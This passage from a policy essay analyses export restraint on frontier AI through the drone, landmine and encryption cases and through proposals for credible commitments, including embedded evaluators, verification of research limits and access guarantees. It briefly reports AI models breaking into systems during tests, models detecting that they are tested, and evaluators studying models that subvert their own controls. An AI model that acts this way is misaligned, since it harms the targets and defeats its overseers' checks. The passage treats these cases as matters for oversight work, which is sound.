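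Belfield argues that advanced AI has similar features. Only one to three companies carry out some of the steps in making AI chips, far fewer than make most nuclear dual-use goods, and the data centres that use the chips are large and consume a lot of power. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so stockpiling them would protect a country from a cut-off only for a short time. He uses the comparison to support a treaty for AI chips, and accepts that the treaty, like the NPT, would be criticised for unfairly dividing states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not.

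In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Mallaby (2026) proposes that the United States and China supply AI to countries that agree not to use it in open and dangerous forms, much as suppliers offered civilian nuclear power to countries that renounced the bomb. His guest Chris McGuire, a former White House official, replies that China did not join the NPT until 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. This delay means that the bargain could work for a long time without one of the main holders of the technology, but also that American suppliers could not count on China's cooperation during those years.

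Belfield's comparison depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways to spread training across many sites, would weaken his case. McGuire raised the same difficulty with running models, because each improvement in efficiency reduces the computing power needed for a given capability, until a small model on an ordinary computer might be able to do something very dangerous. There would then be no scarce material to count, no large site to inspect and no short list of sellers to bring together. McGuire did not think anyone had a good answer to this problem.

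## Drones, landmines and encryption as tests of restraint by users

Drones, landmines and encryption software are easier to make than enriched uranium. Many countries can build a drone or a landmine, and a good programmer can write encryption software at home. The United States has nevertheless limited exports of all three while keeping them for its own use. These cases are closer to AI than the nuclear case is, in that no small group of governments could control the supply.

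### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime, begun in 1987, is an understanding among supplier governments to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its members agree to a "strong presumption of denial" for the most sensitive exports, called Category I. These include any unmanned craft that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. The rule makes sense for cruise missiles, but it also covers the MQ-9 Reaper, a reusable American drone that carries about 1,700 kg.

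The regime limits only exports, so American forces could fly as many Reapers as they liked. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that the United States has carried out thousands of drone strikes. Those strikes probably also advertised the aircraft by showing other governments what it could do.

Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Horowitz and colleagues found that 18 more countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones to one country in that period. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a statistical study of the years 1994 to 2019, found that security threats such as terrorism did not fully explain which countries sought the drones. Regime type also mattered, and non-democracies became more likely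 to obtain them after 2011, when China was entering the market.

It is harder to establish that American refusals sent these buyers to China, but the list of buyers is some evidence. The Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) names Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt as China's main customers for armed drones. Only Pakistan is otherwise a major buyer of Chinese weapons, so the other three apparently went to China specifically for armed drones. Horowitz made the same point about Jordan, an American partner, in comments to The Cipher Brief. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher, told The Wire China (*The Drone Dealer*, 2021) that countries wanting armed drones "only had one choice: China".

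But Chinese drones were much cheaper than Reapers, so some of these governments might have bought them even if Washington had been willing to sell. Fiala, in *China's Drone Diplomacy*, calls China a supplier of last resort, but also notes that China's industrial strategy had made unmanned aircraft a priority. China would probably have become an exporter anyway. Its drones were not always good substitutes. Jordan put its Chinese CH-4 drones up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them.

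China has never belonged to the missile regime, but membership might have made little difference, because the regime's 500 kg payload threshold covered the best American drone but not most of its competitors. The CH-4 has a published payload of about 345 kg and the Wing Loong II, another popular Chinese model, about 480 kg. A member could have sold either after an ordinary case-by-case review, as Turkey, a member, does with its smaller TB2.

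The United States tried to persuade other countries to be careful with armed drones. In October 2016 it issued a joint declaration on their export and use, which CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017) reprints. More than 40 governments signed, but China did not. By the following summer, CNAS counted more than 30 nations that had armed drones or were developing them.

The United States ended its restraint by reinterpreting the regime's rules. In July 2020 the Trump administration decided to treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as belonging to the less sensitive Category II. The Reaper flies at roughly half that speed. The other members had not agreed to this change, and the regime's text stayed the same. In September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review large drones as it reviews crewed military aircraft, instead of as missiles. Officials justified both decisions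 partly by the sales that American companies were losing. One would expect a supplier to respond this way when its customers have found a substitute, but the government took about a decade to do so.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

On 23 October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law suspending all American exports of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close, but the armed forces kept their own. Human Rights Watch's *Export and Transfer of Landmines* reports that the United States had sent more than 5.6 million such mines to 38 countries since 1969.

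By 1992 the United States had little landmine trade left to give up. The U.S. Senate's *Landmine Moratorium Extension Act of 1993*, a bill to prolong the suspension, lists ten commercial export licences over the previous decade, worth $980,000 in total, so American companies were giving up about $98,000 a year. The government had sold another 109,129 mines directly. At least 44 countries had made antipersonnel mines, and the simplest cost about two dollars, so any army that Washington refused could easily have bought them elsewhere.

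Yet other mine exporters stopped too. By July 1993 France had announced an end to its exports, and the European Parliament had called for a five-year halt. That December the Clinton administration wrote to 40 exporting countries asking them to join, according to the Los Angeles Times' *100 Million Potential Killers*. The United Nations General Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium the same month. Italy had issued no export permits since November, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Campaigns to Ban Anti-Personnel Mines*.

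The ICRC's *Moratoria on exports of antipersonnel mines as of March 1996* (1996) lists South Korea and South Africa among the countries that had stopped all exports of these mines. Russia had a three-year moratorium on exporting mines that don't self-destruct. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2005 that there had been almost no trade in antipersonnel mines since the mid-1990s.

The senators behind the 1993 bill said they wanted to set an example, and the order of events is consistent with their having done so. But all these governments were also responding to a growing campaign against mines, which lay in at least 62 countries and were injuring large numbers of civilians. The other exporters also had little revenue to lose. The American example probably helped by offering a simple first step that any government could copy. It may even have helped that the United States kept its own mines, because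 countries such as South Korea, which relied on mines for defence, could follow the example without weakening themselves.

Campaigners objected that export moratoria alone would not reduce the number of victims, and many governments came to agree. Belgium banned the manufacture, use and stockpiling of antipersonnel mines in March 1995. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 did the same for all its members and also banned transfers. The United States never joined, arguing that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula. Some senators had tried to bring American use closer to American export policy. The U.S. Senate's *S. 940* (1995) proposed halting most American use for one year, starting three years after the bill became law, and banning arms sales to any government that exported mines.

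For many years the United States acted almost as if it had joined the Mine Ban Treaty. It used antipersonnel mines in the Gulf War of 1991 and then, officials say, only in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002. Abramson (2026) adds in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that it made no new mines and led the world in paying for mine clearance. It still had about 3 million mines in 2022, according to TRT World's *White House announces US to limit use of anti-personnel landmines*. Landmines are therefore a milder test of self-use than drones, because other governments saw a supplier that kept the weapon but hardly ever used it. Senator Patrick Leahy, who had led the effort in Congress, told the Senate in 2014 that almost all of the 35 countries outside the treaty were following its terms (Congressional Record, 2014).

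Cluster munitions scatter many bomblets, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. From the end of 2007 Congress barred exports of types that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, while American forces kept large stocks of them. More than 100 states have joined a 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, but the United States has not. In July 2023 President Biden overrode the 1% limit and sent cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary ones. The Pentagon put their failure rate at no more than 2.35%. Neither Ukraine nor Russia belonged to the treaty, and both had already used cluster munitions in the war.

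American policy on using antipersonnel mines changed with each president, from Obama's limits in 2014 to Trump's relaxation in 2020 and Biden's return to the limits in 2022. The moratorium on exporting them, which began in 1992, survived all of these changes. Then, in November and December 2024, Biden announced that he would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine under what his administration called a limited exception. Ukraine, unlike the United States, was a member of the Mine Ban Treaty and had promised never to acquire them.

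A year later, a memorandum from the Department of War (2025), formerly the Defense Department, removed the geographic limits on American use. It still requires mines to destroy themselves within 30 days and allows transfers only as US law provides. It therefore loosened the limits on American use much more than those on exports. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), reports images suggesting that American forces may have dropped antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. This is unconfirmed, and the treaty does not ban antivehicle mines.

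The treaty has also lost members for the first time. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left in 2025 and 2026, and Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't permit. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines and that Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting them to allies. If Poland does export them, trade could resume among countries that helped to end it.

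The five governments blamed Russia. The American shipments came only a few months before the first government proposed leaving the treaty, but there is no good evidence that they changed any government's mind. After a quarter of a century, the norm failed where governments feared invasion, but it has mostly survived elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) puts the membership at 162, including Lebanon, which joined during the past year despite its own conflict.

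### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. One way to break it is to try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A machine that tested a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over two years, but trying every 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe.

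In the 1990s Americans could use encryption of any strength within the United States, but the government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Software companies responded by making two versions. An American who downloaded a web browser could get 128-bit encryption, while foreign customers usually got an "export-grade" version with 40 bits.

The US government argued that strong encryption would help criminals and hostile states hide their communications, and it also wanted its intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign messages. A landmine moratorium offered some benefit to countries with minefields. The encryption restriction gave a bank in Frankfurt no reason to accept it, even if the bank agreed about the danger, because weak encryption exposed the bank's customers to thieves and American eavesdropping.

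The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies didn't want to pay for separate domestic and export versions of a product, so the administration also used export rules to influence what Americans could buy. From 1996 it allowed companies to export encryption of any strength if the product included key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the key. Companies could also sell ordinary 56-bit products abroad for two years while they developed ones with key recovery. In 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 broke a 56-bit key in under three days.

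The extent of foreign competition became part of the argument in Washington. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of these used one of five algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. The team judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

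These counts show that foreign customers could get strong encryption without buying American products, but they are weaker evidence that the controls created this supply. The researchers found most of the new entries by searching the web, so some of the increase may reflect better searching, and product counts don't measure sales. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, also paid for part of the work. An official 1996 study, which the survey summarises, had found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed. But it also found that buyers often couldn't tell which products were less secure, and sometimes chose the foreign one because it looked stronger.

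The survey's examples of individual companies are more persuasive than its totals. The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, got into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. According to an American advisory committee quoted in the survey, Brokat had half the European market for internet banking software within about four years. By then encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue, because it had used encryption to sell banks its other products. Baltimore Technologies, a British and Irish company, sold a program that gave export-grade browsers 128-bit protection, so customers could keep their American browser and buy only the stronger encryption from Baltimore.

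The same committee warned that key recovery had damaged trust in American products generally. Foreign governments and security companies were falsely telling customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government, and the official policy made this easy to believe.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department gave up most of its controls on encryption exports, which had restricted sales to nearly all foreigners. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the new rules relied on a review before sale and reports afterwards. The government kept the power to examine sales of strong encryption to the customers it was most worried about, which were foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern.

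Woodward and Rogoyski say the controls failed because cryptographic knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. The controls did fail to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. But for several years many ordinary foreign users had only weak encryption, because that was what came with their browser. American intelligence agencies may have considered that a success, though outsiders cannot measure what the agencies gained.

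The weak versions also lasted much longer than the policy. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, in the software that secures web connections. Many servers still accepted export-grade encryption to accommodate old customers. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could trick both sides into using it, even when both supported much stronger encryption. Some of the vulnerable websites belonged to the US government, so a weakness meant for foreigners also endangered Americans. Selling foreign customers a deliberately weakened AI model could create a similar risk.

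### Substitutes, norms and reversals

Three cases from one country cannot establish a rule, especially since all three are well known and less publicized cases of restraint may have worked better or worse. The three cases can still be evidence against rules stated too confidently.

| | Armed drones | Antipersonnel mines | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States withheld | Large armed drones, from nearly all buyers | All antipersonnel mines | Strong versions; foreigners could buy weak ones |
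| What it kept | Drones that it used in thousands of strikes | Millions of mines, hardly used after 1991 | Encryption of any strength at home |
| Who else could supply | Mainly China | At least 44 countries had made them | Companies in 35 countries by 1999 |
| What others did | China sold to 11 of the 18 new owners | Most exporters stopped, and most states later joined a wider ban | Foreign companies sold what was missing |
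| How the restraint ended | Reinterpretations in 2020 and 2025 | An exception for Ukraine in 2024 | New rules in 2000 |

Export restraint does not always fail when others can make the product. Mines had more potential suppliers than armed drones did, yet restraint spread furthest with mines because the other suppliers were willing to give up a few low-value sales. China stood to gain a growing industry and new diplomatic ties from drones, and Brokat had a whole market to win in encryption. Frontier AI looks more like drones and encryption, since a developer can earn a great deal by serving the customers an American company refuses.

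Other countries can follow a supplier that stops exporting a weapon but keeps it for itself. France and Italy stopped exporting mines while American stocks were still full. Who suffered the harm seems to have mattered more. Governments could see mines injuring farmers and children in the countries that had bought them, so a ban protected the buyers' own people. Strong encryption, by contrast, protected its buyers, and the people most at risk from an armed drone were usually the buyer's enemies. If this explanation is right, foreign governments are more likely to join in restricting an AI model that could escape its owner's control than one that mainly helps its owner spy on others. Mines are only one example, though, and how little exporters lost by stopping could explain much of the result.

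The United States changed its own policy in all three cases, sometimes very quickly, but undoing the effects was harder. It can now offer Reapers to governments that operate Chinese drones, but those governments have already trained crews and stocked parts for the Chinese models. Changing the encryption rules also did not remove the old code from servers.

With mines, the restraint itself was easy to undo because the United States had kept its stockpile. By 2005, 21 countries that had banned antipersonnel mines had reported 2.9 million American-made ones and had destroyed, or begun to destroy, nearly all of them. If the United States had also destroyed its own, it would have had none to send to Ukraine in 2024.

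## Ways to make restraint on AI believable

An AI supplier that keeps a model can change its mind about exports as easily as the United States did about landmines. A promise of restraint therefore needs backing, such as inspections, a deposit or a contract. Which of these works depends on what outsiders doubt. For example, letting inspectors watch how a developer's staff use a model does little to reassure a foreign hospital that fears losing access.

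### Stopping the spread

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out one of the best-known plans for AI nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want to keep AI that could help build weapons away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and the chips could have features that disable them outside approved places. Developers would protect model weights from spies and disloyal staff, and build safeguards against misuse into the models they sell.

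This would slow suppliers' research and make chip sales more cumbersome. But a developer or government that met the security requirements could keep using its own models, so the nonproliferation part of the plan mainly restricts buyers. Hendrycks and his co-authors address a state's use of its own AI separately, under deterrence. A state that tries to dominate others with AI should expect them to sabotage its project. Its rivals would then rely on their own saboteurs rather than on its word. The plan is weakest against open models, because guarding a company's weights doesn't restrict weights that anyone can already download.

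Belfield proposes binding the suppliers too, starting with domestic regulation. A company would have to tell its government about a planned frontier training run and might later need approval for it, as is already required for some high-risk biological experiments. It would also have to meet security standards, report on the use of its data centres, and let independent testers examine a model before release. An International AI Agency would make national rules consistent and check compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency found compliant, and would not use their own chips for excessively risky training runs.

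The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, so AI suppliers that accepted the same checks as their customers would be offering more than the nuclear powers did. Much of the suppliers' own use of AI would still go unchecked, because Belfield's checks mostly cover training and releasing models. A company could train a model with its government's approval, keep it for internal use, and speed up its research without facing the check on release. Enforcement would also be uneven. A small country that broke the rules would lose its supply of chips, but if the United States broke them, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to stop supplying their most powerful partner.

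Belfield expects the burden on companies to be small, because only a few can afford frontier training runs and each does one or two a year. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry of advanced chips. Companies would find inspections harder to accept. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield therefore suggests that inspectors visit only the largest data centres and check randomly chosen chips for tampering. He thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could reassure Japan or Canada about American companies, but China would have little reason to trust it.

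### The same safeguards inside the company

A developer accused of keeping a dangerous model for itself can respond by limiting how its own staff use it. The simplest rule would bar staff from running a model with weaker safeguards than customers get, except in sealed tests that need the safeguards off. The rule would have to apply long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

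Woodward and Rogoyski list some practical measures an organisation can take: giving each AI agent only the credentials it needs, dividing its network into separate parts, making permissions easy to revoke, and recording enough activity to notice a runaway process. They criticise regulators for concentrating on the terms of a model's release and paying too little attention to how organisations deploy it.

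These safeguards would slow the developer down, because a filter that blocks harmless coding requests would annoy the company's own engineers as much as its customers. Researchers who study a model's dangerous abilities would also need the exception for sealed tests fairly often. That exception is the main weakness, because OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins all began in tests that would have qualified for it. Someone outside the testing team would have to confirm that a test environment really is sealed before anyone switched the safeguards off. Even then, foreign customers could not see whether the company was following the rule.

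### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. This has a precedent in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American plant since 1978 (Scher, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). But those inspectors work for the government, whereas the AI companies choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them.

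Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic is paying for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but the joint business gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

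METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early discussions with Hugging Face.

The right to publish was the hardest term to settle. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted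 only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors, including while OpenAI's staff are using them. The research group Transluce is spending six weeks on site. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR's two assessments will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

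This is much more access than outsiders had before, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

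Unapproved conversations between staff and outside evaluators matter because staff often know about problems that no document records. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators learn less from frightened staff whatever the reason for the dismissals.

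Companies have real reasons to limit evaluators' access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes seven kinds of security risk that evaluators bring, including stolen models, compromised passwords and access that continues after the work has ended. Google supported the research, but the risks are plausible. A thief who took the weights through an evaluator's account would undo the developer's export restraint, so a developer that allows inspection has to accept a somewhat higher risk that its model will spread.

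How much outsiders can learn from embedded evaluation depends on whether evaluators can publish unfavorable findings. A careless developer would willingly invite evaluators if it could cut their criticism, so the invitation alone would barely change the probabilities in the earlier Bayesian example. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This may be the most valuable term in Apollo's contract because, although it reveals nothing about the models, it at least lets a foreign ministry see what nobody checked. The ministry would also want to know whether the findings made any difference. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

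### Checking a limit on AI research

A developer or a state could go further and promise to stop some of its AI research. This would answer the complaint about self-use most directly, because the supplier would give up the activity that widens its lead. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how other countries could check such a promise. He starts from a draft treaty he co-wrote, which would halt the development of superhuman AI, but most of the methods he describes would also suit a narrower limit.

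He lists 28 measures, and the most developed are those for companies that have declared themselves to inspectors. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also review large training runs for new methods, which would limit even projects they had not found. Researchers on such a project might discover a better training method on a few hidden chips, but they could not use it in a large monitored data centre without the inspectors noticing.

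The hidden chips are the main difficulty. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took fewer than eight H100 chips, or the equivalent, to develop. That is about 1% of the computing threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. New ideas often have to work at a larger scale before they are useful, and larger experiments are easier to detect. But he still considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects it to get worse as AI takes over the research, because a secret project may then no longer need rare experts, who might talk.

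Scher acknowledges other gaps. Nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so inspectors could not certify that a model is too weak to do AI research. Current models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Methods for verifying what chips are doing still need substantial development, and a company would struggle to prove that it monitors all the work its models do. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering could be used sooner, and Scher expects them to be the best ways of finding secret projects.

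The measures would place a heavy burden on companies and their staff. Some would have inspectors oversee monitoring software on researchers' computers, and Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for repression. A less burdensome option is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. A developer could adopt this immediately, without a treaty. It would make a lie harder to organise, though Scher thinks it would fail against a highly competent cheat. He is uncertain overall how easily countries could verify limits on AI research.

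### Promising not to use AI against rivals

A rival state may accept that an American model is dangerous and well guarded, and still fear how the United States will use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest worry that a frightened adversary might attack first. By "restraint" they mean limits on how a state uses AI, not on whom it sells to. They focus on the US government because it would carry out any hostile act and can buy what the companies build.

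To make its restraint believable, the United States would have to send a costly signal, because verbal assurances alone carry no cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal by when the state bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public promise that would hurt its reputation if broken |
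| Sunk cost | Now | None; the money is gone | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | None; it keeps paying | The upkeep of a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | A deposit held by a third party |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and that the signal costs 30. If the 30 is a sunk cost, the government ends up with 70 if it breaks its promise and loses 30 if it keeps it. It is therefore 100 better off breaking the promise, just as it would be without the signal. A larger sunk cost would not change this, and an aggressive government might willingly pay it to keep its rivals calm until it was strong enough to act. The same is true of costs paid in instalments.

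If the 30 is a deposit that the government recovers by behaving well, it gains 70 by breaking the promise and nothing by keeping it, so it still breaks it. A deposit of 100 or more would work. Patell and Guest prove the corresponding result for tying hands: the promise holds only if the government loses at least as much by breaking it as it gains. An aggressive government then behaves like a peaceful one, so the rival no longer needs to know which it is facing. In the Bayesian example, by contrast, the outsider was trying to work out the supplier's motives.

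Two problems make AI an especially hard case. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that if powerful AI made the United States far richer and stronger, a deposit that looks enormous today could become trivial, and other countries might no longer be able to punish a broken promise. In the example, the prize might grow from 100 to 10,000 while the deposit stayed at 100. The second, the type-shift problem, is that intentions change. A sincere, peaceful president may lose an election or become more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

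Patell and Guest's most concrete idea for a deposit is that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The United States would keep the benefit of the chips unless it attacked someone, in which case the host could seize or destroy them. This avoids the question of when to return the deposit. However, the United States would have to risk losing a large part of its computing power to a foreign government, and Patell and Guest admit that a sufficiently powerful America might take the chips back by force.

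The surest approach is to remove the option of attacking, through what Patell and Guest call "foreclosure guarantees". The United States might build AI that cannot design certain weapons, or that refuses to do so no matter who asks. It might also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. If rivals could be certain of such limits, they would not have to rely on American intentions.

With current methods, rivals could not be certain that an American model would refuse military work. Developers cannot yet make a model refuse reliably, and whoever holds the weights can cheaply train a refusal away. Rivals would also have to be convinced that the United States had no secret model without the limits. Even a model that refused all military work might help invent something with military uses or build a successor that does not refuse.

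Patell and Guest also suggest steps the United States could take soon. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its models should behave, publish any changes to them, and strengthen Congress's control over military action. They think none of these would be enough alone. They conclude that a credible commitment would be very difficult if adversaries were sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it, and might then require both major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about the more likely case, in which adversaries are unsure about both, because a modest increase in confidence might be enough to prevent an attack.

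### Making access dependable

Allied customers mostly want to know that their service will continue. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allied governments negotiate assurances like those countries use for energy and defence supplies. The supplier's government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before restricting one, and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. It would also let certain users, such as allied cyber security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, keep their access even if general access stopped.

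The supplying government would give up some secrecy and freedom of action by publishing its criteria for restricting access. The criteria can also help an adversary by revealing which capabilities worry the United States, and they may be out of date within months. A government that wanted to preserve its freedom of action could write them so broadly that customers would learn nothing from them.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) proposes that, in return for access, allies meet common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, check their users and limit onward transfers. This would give the supplier a reason to maintain access, because an ally that lost it would have no reason to keep fulfilling these duties. It would also make the ally's conduct easier to judge. However, honest customers would still depend on their government's performance. A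 hospital, for example, could lose its model because its country had failed to police somebody else.

Hosting the model in the customer's country helps only if the customer has the legal right and the technical means to keep it running after the supplier withdraws. The June 2026 order bound Anthropic wherever its models ran, so it would also have covered a local data centre run by the company. Software companies sometimes leave their source code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier fails. A developer could do the same with model weights, but this would create another copy that thieves could steal, and the developer's government would have to accept that it could not recall the model.

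Another option is benefit-sharing, in which a country that accepts limits on its own AI gets a share of what the suppliers' AI can do. Belfield's proposed international agency would promote access to AI and check compliance, and countries in good standing could keep buying chips. He also suggests that the United States and its allies build frontier models in a joint public-private project. Allies that owned part of such a project would be in a better position than customers of an American company. But Washington would have to share control of its most valuable technology, and countries outside the alliance might see the project as just a larger group that excludes them.

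A load of fuel from the nuclear fuel bank stays useful for a long time, but a share of this year's AI soon becomes obsolete. A country that gave up training its own frontier models would therefore need a promise of access to models that nobody has built yet.

### Weaker versions for some countries

The United States could sell different versions of a model to different countries instead of choosing between full access and none. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts that close allies will bargain for better models and shorter delays, while other countries will get more limited versions with closer monitoring. The article compares this with arms sales, in which the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment for itself and sold allies something less capable. But a developer can change a hosted model every day, while an exported fighter aircraft mostly stays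 as it was on delivery.

Selling a weaker version costs the developer less than refusing to sell, because it still brings in revenue. The customer gets something useful and has less reason to look for a substitute. The developer can also match the restriction more closely to the danger, for instance by removing advanced hacking skills and leaving everything else.

A customer can easily tell when it has no access, but it may not notice if its model has become slightly worse at certain tasks. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 would give customers good reason to worry about this. A supplier could publish the differences between versions and let a testing body in the customer's country measure them, which Britain's AI Security Institute could already do. The tests would have to be repeated regularly, because the supplier could change the model after passing the first one.

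Offering different versions to different countries also weakens the claim that a restriction is about danger. If the concern is accidents or crime, a well-run hospital in Brazil should get the same model as one in Canada. A ranking that follows diplomatic relations suggests that the supplier is rewarding its friends. The article itself predicts that access will become an alliance benefit that Washington can expand or withdraw. That may be good diplomacy, but it gives countries near the bottom of the ranking little reason to believe a warning about risk. The weaker version can also leave them exposed, because their banks may have a model without advanced cyber skills while attackers use a better one they stole or an open model with the safeguards removed.

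### One guarantee against the order of June 2026

Most proposals for access guarantees stop at general principles. A specific clause is easier to test, and this one is invented:

> The United States will not order a developer to withdraw a model from an approved customer in a partner country without 60 days' notice and published reasons. In an emergency, it may suspend access immediately for up to 14 days, but must give the partner government its reasons within 48 hours. Only a joint panel may extend the suspension. If the United States breaks these terms, it will pay the customer's costs of changing supplier.

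The government would presumably have declared an emergency on Friday 12 June, and approved customers would have lost both models that evening, as they did in reality. The clause would have prevented this only if Anthropic had checked those customers in advance and the order had exempted them.

Ottawa and other partner governments would have had an explanation by Sunday 14 June. Anthropic said it did not get one. A partner that knew whether the problem was a fault in the safeguards or suspected Chinese access could have advised its hospitals and banks on what to do next.

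The 14 days would have ended on 26 June, the day some American institutions regained access to Mythos 5. Under the clause, approved foreign customers would also have regained access that day, unless the panel had agreed to a longer suspension. The actual controls ended on 30 June, so the guarantee would have shortened these customers' wait by about four days.

The main benefit of a firm 14-day limit is protection from a long shutdown, since it would shorten an 18-day one by only four days and take a lot of negotiation to secure. Suppose a customer thinks a future order has an 80% chance of lasting 18 days and a 20% chance of lasting a year. The expected interruption is then about 87 days, and the limit would reduce it to 14. A company that could never build its work around an expected interruption of 87 days might well accept one of 14.

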